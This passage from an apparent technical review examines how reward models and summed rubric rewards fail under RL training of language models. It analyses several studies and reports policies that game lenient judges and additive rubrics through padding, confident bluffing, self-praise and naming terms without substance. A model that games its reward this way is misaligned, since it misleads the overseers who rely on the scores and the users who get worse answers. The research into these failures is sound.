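where P picks out the part of w that lies along those directions and α sets the strength of the edit. On the flaws they targeted, the edit raised the rate of preferring good answers by more than 20 percentage points on average. On the other flaws, three of the eight reward models got slightly worse.

Next they split each direction into a part related to general style, estimated by contrasting long answers with short ones, and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered the success rate on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that sensitivity to these flaws is multidimensional and comes from interacting directions rather than separate biases towards single features.

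The first half of this conclusion is well supported, since no single style direction accounts for the failures. The second half doesn't follow in the sense that matters here, because the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so directions in h can't interact in it. Success rates can rise faster than the separate gains suggest even when the scores themselves add up. Suppose a reward model overrates a flawed answer by 1.0 and each of two corrections reduces that error by 0.6. Either one alone leaves the ranking wrong, but both together correct it. A crossed edit to the text would test for interactions directly, including any that arise in the network before the weighted sum.

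### Feature imprints

Researchers can also estimate many effects at once from answers that already exist. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 preference pairs for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted the equation

reward = effect of the prompt + Σ βᵢ · (1 if feature i is present, otherwise 0) + error.

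They call βᵢ the feature's imprint. They compared two versions of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, from before and after training on this dataset. Harmlessness's imprint rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while eloquence's fell from 1.40 to 0.81. For scale, the later model's rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.

The equation contains no products of features, so it can return only main effects, even if the reward model uses interactions. The imprint of 0.81 could mean that eloquence adds 0.81 to every answer. It could also mean that eloquence adds 1.62 to harmless answers and nothing to harmful ones, if the two kinds are equally common and equally often eloquent. Adding the product "harmless and eloquent" to the regression would distinguish these cases. Revel and colleagues already have the labels to do this, but they caution that some labels changed when a different language model assigned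 them.

They also had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while trying to preserve the meaning. The reward model then agreed with the human choice on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. Among the features they tracked, only positivity reliably predicted new disagreements. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by about 13%. This is again an average effect of tone, and doesn't show whether a cheerful tone matters more in a helpful answer than in an unhelpful one.

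### Measuring an interaction with "not X, but Y"

Only one of the four audits described here, *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), reports an interaction in the scores. It studied the Mandarin phrase "bushi X, ershi Y" ("not X, but Y"), which is useful when the context gives someone a reason to believe X. For example, a user who has upgraded a processor without success may well need to hear that the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the same contrast corrects a mistake that nobody made.

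The researchers collected 307 uses of the contrast from the answers of five commercial language models. They classified the contrast as called for by the context in 141 cases, correct but unnecessary in 162, and defective in four. For each answer, they made one version that reversed the order ("Y, not X") and another that kept only Y. Five reward models scored the versions, and two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, compared them with the original.

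They report how much more a scorer favors the original phrase when the context calls for it than when it doesn't. This difference is the interaction between using the phrase and needing it, and it would be clearly positive for a scorer with good judgement.

On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude's average preference for the original over the version with only Y was 0.632 when the contrast was needed and 0.630 when nothing had raised X. The main effect was therefore about 0.13, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two cases, was 0.002. GPT-6.1-sol preferred the original much less strongly, at 0.519 when nothing had raised X, and its interaction was also close to zero.

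The results for the reward models were similar. Three of the five preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of the unnecessary cases, excluding ties, while one had a weaker preference for it and one favored the reversed order. Pooled over all five, the interaction was 0.002 standard deviations of the original answers' scores for reversing the order and 0.015 for deleting X. The second figure is barely distinguishable from zero, and it may not reflect sensitivity to context, because deleting X from a needed correction also deletes useful information.

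Peng and colleagues don't claim that the interaction is exactly zero, and their data couldn't show that. The intervals around Claude's two averages allow a difference of about 0.03, roughly a quarter of the main effect. Mislabeled cases would also shrink the measured interaction. Two human annotators agreed on the broad category for 77% of a sample of 100. If the final labels are about as reliable as one annotator's, the measured interaction would be around three quarters of the real one, which is not enough shrinkage to reduce a large interaction to 0.002. A bigger worry is that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was one of the judges and also produced the labels, which the researchers then audited.

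Peng and colleagues also edited only the phrase and not its context, which is half of a crossed edit. The needed and unneeded uses therefore come from different answers, which differ in other ways, such as where the contrast appears. Needed contrasts typically came about a third of the way through an answer, while those that repeated a point already made came near the end. Writing two contexts for the same sentence, one that needs the contrast and one that doesn't, would remove this difference.

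One of their cases helps distinguish a missing interaction from a failure to notice the problem. A commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title says that he won it not because he finally won but because of more than twenty years of effort. Claude, the judge, called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". Claude mentioned the flaw, but the flaw did not cancel the credit it gave for style.

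### Edits that change too much

Crossed edits work only if each one changes a single feature, which is difficult to arrange. One coding task in RM-Bench asks for a function that rounds halves away from zero. The concise wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which doesn't do this. The detailed wrong answer uses the same function and adds a sentence claiming that it does, so the longer answer contains a second error. If a reward model penalized that sentence, the penalty would wrongly appear in the calculation as an interaction between length and correctness. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are also longer on average than the detailed right ones (406 tokens compared with 351).

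It is also hard to decide what counts as a good result. Many audits treat style as something a reward model should ignore. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds this assumption into a repair for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The method identifies internal features associated with overrated wrong steps, then averages the score over the presence and absence of those features. This makes sense for catchphrases in mathematics. Applied to confidence in the four-cell table, it would give every right answer 0.7 and every wrong answer −0.2. That would remove the bias towards bluffing and earn full marks in an audit that rewards indifference to style, but a bluff and an honest hedge would get the same score.

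### Answers that no test contains

Crossed edits produce combinations of features that are rare in ordinary data, such as confident wrong answers. But they only cover the features someone chose to cross, and optimization can find other combinations.

Song and colleagues describe a search that keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions to a mathematics problem. One step required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The process reward model scored this step 0.973, and the search ended in a wrong answer. A test built from typical student mistakes might never include such a step.

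Good results on ordinary answers are therefore only a rough guide to what training will produce. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same kind of data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as proxies, and optimized a policy against each proxy. A proxy's accuracy on fixed pairs had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. The proxies differed only through random label errors, so this uncertainty arises even when nobody has deliberately removed an interaction. RM-Bench's results had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of trained policies on other tasks, but that comparison used only four reward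 models.

Wen and colleagues also predicted the results of reinforcement learning better with pairs that compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one than with pairs from lower in the ranking. They suggest that stronger optimization moves the policy towards answers near the top, so errors there matter more. A crossed test meant to predict training should therefore edit the highest-scoring answers the policy can already produce.

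## Training runs against summed criteria

Tests on fixed answers can show that a reward model ignores a combination of features, but not whether a policy would learn to exploit the gap in training. In 2026, several groups published training runs in which a policy optimized a rubric's weighted sum. Their results are hard to interpret because the score can rise while the answers get worse for several reasons. The judge may pass a criterion that the answer fails, the rubric may leave out something important, or the sum may miss an interaction between criteria the rubric does include. Only a missed interaction comes from adding up the scores, and most of the published evidence concerns judge errors and omissions from the rubric.

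### A weak judge and a strong one

In the most detailed study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, with GRPO. One set of runs used about 12,500 medical prompts and another used about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. All the criteria had positive weights, so the reward was a plain weighted sum.

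Each domain had two training runs that differed only in the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts in each domain. The policy never trained on the panel's verdicts.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

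| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The weak judge's policy did improve at first. The panel's average score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. The strong judge's policy reached 0.319 on HealthBench and finished at 0.316. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the weak-judge run showed the same pattern as the 7-billion-parameter one, with the rejected share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. Each configuration ran only once, so chance in training may explain some of the differences.

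Judge error explains the contrast between the two judges. Both used the same rubrics and summed the criteria the same way, so a missing interaction can't account for it. But the panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's errors.

### A conjunction lost inside one criterion

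Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and used language models to describe and sort them. In the largest group, 32.9% of the total, a criterion required several things together and the judge passed an answer that lacked at least one. For example, if the criterion is "names the likely condition and explains when to seek urgent care", the judge might pass an answer that only names the condition. In another 16.6% of cases, the answer included the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion also required.

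These failed conjunctions came from the judge's errors, not from summing the criteria. The "and" was inside a single criterion, and the grading instructions required an answer to meet every part of a criterion to pass it. An accurate judge would have captured this interaction, even with a reward that added up the criteria. The strong judge wrongly gave credit about one seventh as many times as the weak one, with errors in nearly the same proportions.

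If the judge is lenient, scoring a two-part criterion as a whole can give a weaker incentive to complete an answer than scoring the parts separately and adding the scores. Suppose the criterion is worth one point. If designers split it into two half-point criteria, including the second part always earns half a point. If they keep it whole and the judge passes half-complete answers 80% of the time, including the second part raises the expected score by only 0.2 points. Keeping the criterion whole gives a stronger incentive only if the judge passes fewer than half of the half-complete answers.

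The 32.9% is a share of the errors, not the rate at which judges get compound criteria wrong. Calculating that rate would also require the number of compound criteria they graded correctly.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Even the policy trained with the strong judge did worse than the untrained model when a panel of three models compared their answers without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested both on 500 medical prompts. The panel chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it did not.

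The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. Overall quality fell by 1.02. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward adding content. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a list of three symptoms, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward the absence of something, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of absence criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

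Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. When they followed the same prompts through training, satisfying more presence criteria had a correlation of 0.53 with length, 0.20 with the number of wrong claims, and about zero with the share of claims that were wrong. The policy may therefore make more errors only because it makes more claims.

This finding mainly concerns criteria that the rubric omitted or underweighted. In principle, an additive reward could penalize padding and false claims if the rubric gave them enough weight. An interaction would exist if, for example, adding a fact improved a short answer but made a long one worse, but the study doesn't test this.

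### Adding a score for precision

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Eat Your Precision* that the usual sum of rubric criteria measures only recall, which is how much of the desired content an answer covers. Their reward, FORK, also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, the judge first matches them to the criteria they help meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among its matching sentences, so four sentences that make the same point get a quarter each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit from all criteria reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. The reward then combines precision and recall:

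reward = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall).

Here β sets the weight on recall and is not the KL penalty. At β = 1 the formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which favours balance between them. An answer with recall 0.6 and precision 0.2 scores 0.3, while one with 0.4 on both scores 0.4, although both average 0.4. Recall is still a weighted sum of criteria, but the complete reward is no longer additive because it contains a conjunction within each sentence and an interaction between precision and recall.

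Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical prompts with several rewards. GPT-5.4 graded the results.

| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Average length (characters) | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Standard weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Sum with two extra criteria, for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
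| Sum with more weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The standard run reproduced the earlier pattern. Satisfaction of presence criteria rose by 15.0 points and satisfaction of absence criteria fell by 3.2. In one answer about an allergic cough, the policy wished the user well, signed off as "Qwen", and answered the question again, repeating this several times.

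The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of addition, so it doesn't show that no additive reward can fix the problem. Each of the two extra criteria covers the whole answer, so a single unnecessary sentence or false claim is enough to fail it. If every sampled answer fails a criterion, that criterion gives GRPO no difference to reward. The effect of the extra criteria is also diluted by the others in the rubric, which number about 30 on average. FORK's precision score, in contrast, can improve with each unnecessary sentence the policy removes.

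A closer test kept the precision score but replaced the harmonic mean of precision and recall with a simple average. This raised precision slightly, from 53.2% to 55.3%, but lowered recall from 32.5% to 26.2%. A graded precision score was therefore enough to prevent the collapse in precision, even without an interaction between precision and recall. The harmonic mean stopped the policy from making up for poor coverage with high precision. This is direct evidence of compensation under a sum, although it comes from a single comparison and the averaged reward still had the conjunction within each sentence.

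The win rates are less reliable. Ryu and colleagues used the same rubric-free judging instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues. Those instructions tell judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Under different instructions, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and the win rate of a variant with precision criteria written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. The 78.4% preference for the untrained model in the earlier study may depend just as heavily on the instructions.

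One science answer from the standard run resembles the citation problem. The policy correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as 2π, then added a verification step in which it called the force conservative. A conservative force would do zero work around the circle, but the policy kept its original answer. A rubric that gave separate credit for a correct result and for attempting a check would reward both, even though they contradict each other.

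### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary runs, nobody knows exactly which errors the judge makes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the errors themselves. One judge gave each answer a clean score for quality. A second judge looked for a chosen feature, and the policy's reward was

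proxy = clean score + 0.5 · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The experiments tested four features: particular words, phrases that bless the reader, self-praise, and a fixed format. Each was planted in two training sets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to produce the feature, and its proxy score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. It didn't exploit blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features rarely occur in answers to those prompts.

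Training on the clean score raised the policy's HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus instead lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, clean training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the bonus lowered it to 23.7.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also studied how long each bias took to appear. They used the answers from the first 60 steps to calculate the odds ratio between the planted feature and task success, the measure used earlier for confidence and correctness.

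| Feature planted on VerInstruct | Odds ratio with success | Training step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Their explanation is that a feature common in good answers gets reinforced along with them, so the policy learns to earn the bonus sooner. Six runs are weak evidence for this, especially since the features differ in other ways. If the pattern holds, though, a policy should quickly learn to earn an undeserved bonus for confidence, because confident answers are more often right.

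These runs show what a false main effect can do, but they don't test a missing interaction. The planted feature has no value in any answer, and the proxy adds the same bonus for it in all of them. The same setup could test an interaction if the clean score rewarded confidence in right answers and penalized it in wrong ones, while the proxy gave the average bonus for both.

### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum but randomly removed a share of the rubric's criteria, typically 30% or 50%, before calculating the reward at each step. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The idea is that a policy gains less from learning a trick for one criterion if that criterion is often left out of the reward.

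The trained policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini judged their answers during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded their answers to medical and science prompts they hadn't trained on. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest policy.

| Run | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
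|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the later decline but barely changed the best score. The gains varied among the smaller models, and 50% dropout did not help the smallest model in medicine. The largest model did slightly worse in medicine with 60% of the criteria removed than with none removed. Removing similarly worded criteria together added a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest model. Nearly all these figures come from single runs.

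Dropout doesn't add an interaction to the reward. Write δₖ for the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k and the average verdict for all answers to that prompt. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage over the group is Σ wₖδₖ. Yang and colleagues show that if each criterion has probability f of being dropped, independently of the others, the advantage has

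mean = (1 − f) · Σ wₖδₖ and variance = f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ²δₖ².

On average, dropout only shrinks the original additive signal. It also adds noise, which is greatest for answers that owe their advantage to one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why dropout helps.

With dropout, the model would therefore still learn to bluff, but more slowly. On a prompt where the sampled answers are all wrong and differ only in confidence, GRPO pushes towards bluffing as hard as before when the confidence criterion is present, and not at all when it is absent. With 50% dropout, the average push is half as strong, but never towards hedging.

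Less exploitation of judge errors better explains the measured gains. The training judge passed some criteria that the stronger judge rejected. For the largest model, 50% dropout cut the share of such criteria from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The science gains were largest on demanding criteria. At step 600, the pass rate for criteria that required a comparison was 55.9% with dropout and 41.9% without, while the rates for criteria that required an example were 63.4% and 59.5%. This fits the argument that a sum encourages a policy to neglect hard criteria, but the runs didn't test that separately from judge error.

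### A hand-written reward with an interaction

An earlier experiment did build an interaction into the reward. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) tried to imitate a large reward model with a few features that anyone could calculate. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on the imitation reward and checked whether the large model's score rose too.

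Rewarding length alone failed. The large model's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the answers kept getting longer. Kim and Seo then added a measure of non-repetition, based on the share of three-word sequences that are unique, and a measure of how closely the answer's content matches the question. Their final reward also depended on the type of question:

- open-ended question: length · non-repetition · relevance to the question
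- closed-ended question: non-repetition · similarity to a reference answer

With this reward, the large model's score rose almost every time the imitation's did, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 on two datasets.

The reward contains two kinds of interaction. One comes from multiplying the features, which makes extra length worth more in a relevant answer than in an irrelevant one. When Kim and Seo added the features instead, the average answer grew from 165 to 199 tokens, and the score on a collection of unfamiliar language tasks fell from 34.9 to 31.4. The win rate on a general benchmark hardly changed, falling from 37.2% to 36.2%. But a product of positive scores ranks answers exactly as the sum of their logarithms does, so part of the difference between multiplying and adding may come from the scale of the features.

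The other interaction is between length and question type, since length earns credit only when the question is open-ended. Kim and Seo tested this by assigning question types at random, which kept both formulas but no longer matched them to the questions. The score on unfamiliar tasks fell from 34.9 to 28.4, and the win rate from 37.2% to 34.8%. This is better evidence for the value of an interaction than most of the 2026 runs provide, although random assignment may also have changed how many questions used each formula.

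Rubrics written for individual prompts can already include this kind of interaction between question and answer, because they can reward detail on one question and a single fact on another.

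## Experiments that change only how the scores are combined

Most of the training runs against summed criteria varied the judge or the rubric, so lenient verdicts or missing criteria could explain much of the damage. Isolating the effect of addition requires keeping the criteria, prompts and training method fixed and changing only how the scores are combined. The experiments that come closest to this show that aggregation matters, but their results conflict on whether strictly requiring all the criteria to be met at once works better than adding up their scores.

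### The same medical criteria under different rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used. A typical rubric had 20 to 30 criteria. The prompts, GRPO settings and training judge were the same for every version of the reward, and each version had three training runs with different random seeds.

They then graded the policies on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage is the usual summed score on criteria written for each prompt, so it resembles the score that training optimizes. Appropriateness uses separate criteria, only about two per prompt, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by clearly stating an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, while a different language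 model judged the answers during training.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
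| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

For the grouped version, a language model sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and the judge passed a group only if every item in it held. For the holistic score, the judge read the whole checklist and rated the answer from 1 to 10. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names a flaw, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else the answer contains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote these descriptions and graded the results, but in one run with descriptions from another model, appropriateness changed by less than two points.

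Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by 28.1. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the lost points, or about a third. This is unlikely to be luck, since the worst grouped run scored 31.9 and the best summed run 28.4. With an 8-billion-parameter model, all three alternatives again beat the sum. Appropriateness was about 41 for grouping, 46 for ProRubric and 48 for the holistic score, compared with 29.5 for the sum and 62.5 before training.

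One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum replies with 10,890 characters and fails both physician criteria. One of these is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric policy passes both criteria with a reply of 5,277 characters.

When the researchers repeated the runs and saved the policy every 50 steps, they found that most of the drop in appropriateness under the sum came early. It fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50, then fell to 35.3.

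No version of the reward in the table brought the policy back to its untrained level, and the results don't favor strict conjunction in particular. Partial credit for each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and a holistic score lets the judge combine the criteria in any way. None of these rewards gives points for a criterion by itself.

The comparison also slightly changes the judge's task. For the sum, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, but here it gives one verdict per group, based on whether all the criteria in the group are met. This could change how carefully it grades them. A cleaner test would collect a separate verdict on every criterion, as for the sum, and then multiply the verdicts within each group.

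### What the rewards favor before training

Without training anything, the researchers also checked what each reward would encourage. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited them to mimic what trained policies do, and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
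| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the scores are summed, removing an answer's main recommendation changes the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase does. If the answer also gains a medical term, its reward rises well above the original's, because the added term more than compensates for the missing recommendation.

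Grouping removes the reward for naming an item, but it doesn't increase the key advice's effect on the score. Deleting that advice lowers the score by 0.8 points, about the same as when the scores are summed. The grouped policy therefore probably did better because fragments stopped earning credit, not because the reward penalized answers without the crucial decision.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a formula that explains both results. Suppose an answer meets each criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. Raising pᵢ slightly then raises the expected reward at the rate

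(weight of i's group / total weight) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group).

When scores are summed, the expected score rises with the probability of meeting criterion i at a rate equal to that criterion's share of the total weight. If n equally weighted criteria are instead grouped, so that they score only when all are met, and each is met independently with probability p, the incentive to meet any one of them is multiplied by n · pⁿ⁻¹. With eight criteria, this factor is 1/16 when p is 0.5 and 3.8 when p is 0.9, and it passes 1 at about p = 0.74. An untrained model usually fails several criteria in a group, so adding or deleting one item barely changes its score.

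The formula suggests that a policy should finish nearly complete groups first. Groups one criterion short of complete did end up complete more often than the others, but this also happened when the scores were summed, so conjunction can't be the reason.

ProRubric still adds up its groups, so an answer can earn more by covering more of them. The researchers inserted relevant but unrequested material into medical answers, either at the end or in the middle. On the 35 answers where the two insertions were of similar length, material at the end raised the reward by 41 points under the sum and 49 under ProRubric. This is consistent with the ProRubric policy's answers being more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

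### Length, weights and the KL penalty

The trained policies write so much that length is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers tested it and several others by changing something other than how the scores are combined.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
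| Sum, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |
| Sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points, so length alone doesn't make an answer bad.

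The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have risen from 13.5% of the total to about 38%. The reweighting made no difference to appropriateness, which is consistent with the earlier argument that no fixed set of weights suits every case.

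Under the sum, a KL penalty of 0.01 reduced coverage and did little to improve appropriateness. A penalty of 0.04 restored most of the appropriateness but removed two thirds of the gain in coverage, so it worked largely by preventing the policy from learning. The tradeoff was better under ProRubric, where a penalty of 0.01 brought appropriateness to 48.0 and kept nearly half of the gain in coverage. At 0.04, ProRubric led the sum by 4.3 points, less than the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as their test.

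The added criterion complicates the case against summing scores. It requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it weighs as much as an average ProRubric group. With it, the plain sum reached 34.2, almost as high as grouping the original criteria. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Still, a designer who had thought of it could have recovered about as much appropriateness without any conjunction. The criterion also added 6.3 points to ProRubric and 7.4 to the holistic score, so it and the change of aggregation seem to fix partly different problems.

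Even this criterion did little to penalize answers that omitted the decision. The training judge marked it unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers, in 82% after the researchers added rubric terms, and in 57% after they deleted the key sentence, so the judge was reacting mostly to the added clutter.

Using the rubrics only to choose examples did no such harm. RubricHub includes model answers, each the best of six by rubric score. After training to imitate them, Qwen3-4B scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above its untrained level, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Choosing among six answers applies far less optimization pressure than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because the model was copying answers from a collection instead of optimizing its own.

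### Science, writing and the choice of grader

The pattern is weaker outside medicine, and it reverses for writing. For each of four subjects, the researchers trained separate policies and graded 200 answers on the same general criteria, such as avoiding repetition and adapting to the user. The table shows the change from the untrained model, averaged over three seeds.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
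|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. ProRubric also rewrites the criteria, so its science result is weak evidence about the effect of aggregation alone. Rewriting the criteria one by one and then summing their scores also helped little.

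A likely reason is that science criteria often require a derivation, which a policy can't satisfy just by mentioning a term. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers, compared with 37 of 300 in medicine. But the science rubrics also had fewer criteria, about 7.5 per question instead of roughly 30, and some had negative weights. With only four subjects, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of subject and rubric structure. They also have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

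All these scores depend on a model grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On HealthBench's collection of physician verdicts, it scored 0.62 for agreement, where 1 is perfect, close to the average physician's 0.65. On complex responses its agreement fell to 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians, which is a concern because the trained models' answers run to 10,000 characters. GPT-5.6-luna, a grader from another company, scored every model lower but also scored grouping about 8 points higher than the sum. It rated plain grouping slightly above ProRubric.

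The two graders disagree more when they compare whole answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model to the medical policy trained on the sum, one in 66% of the pairs it decided and the other in 94%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric policy in only 33% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the policy trained on the sum, and GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model. The evidence that grouping beats the sum in medicine is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats no training.

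### A sum that works like a logical AND

Grouping requires someone to decide which criteria belong together. Wang and colleagues avoid this step by transforming each reward before adding it to the others. They call an answer good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an answer is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's score on that property and r_ref is the reference answer's score.

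Suppose developers want the policy to produce answers that are good on every property. Training with a KL penalty multiplies an answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), so at β = 1 the right reward is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and the answer, this chance is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

reward = Σ log σ(rᵢ − r_ref,i).

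The raw sum gives the same score to the two answers from earlier, one with a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties and the other with chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The transformed rewards are log 0.9 + log 0.9 = −0.21 for the balanced answer and log 0.45 + log 0.99 = −0.81 for the lopsided one. The difference is 0.60, so training at β = 1 multiplies the balanced answer's odds relative to the lopsided one by e^0.60, or about 1.8, which is the ratio of their chances of being good on both properties (0.81 to 0.45).

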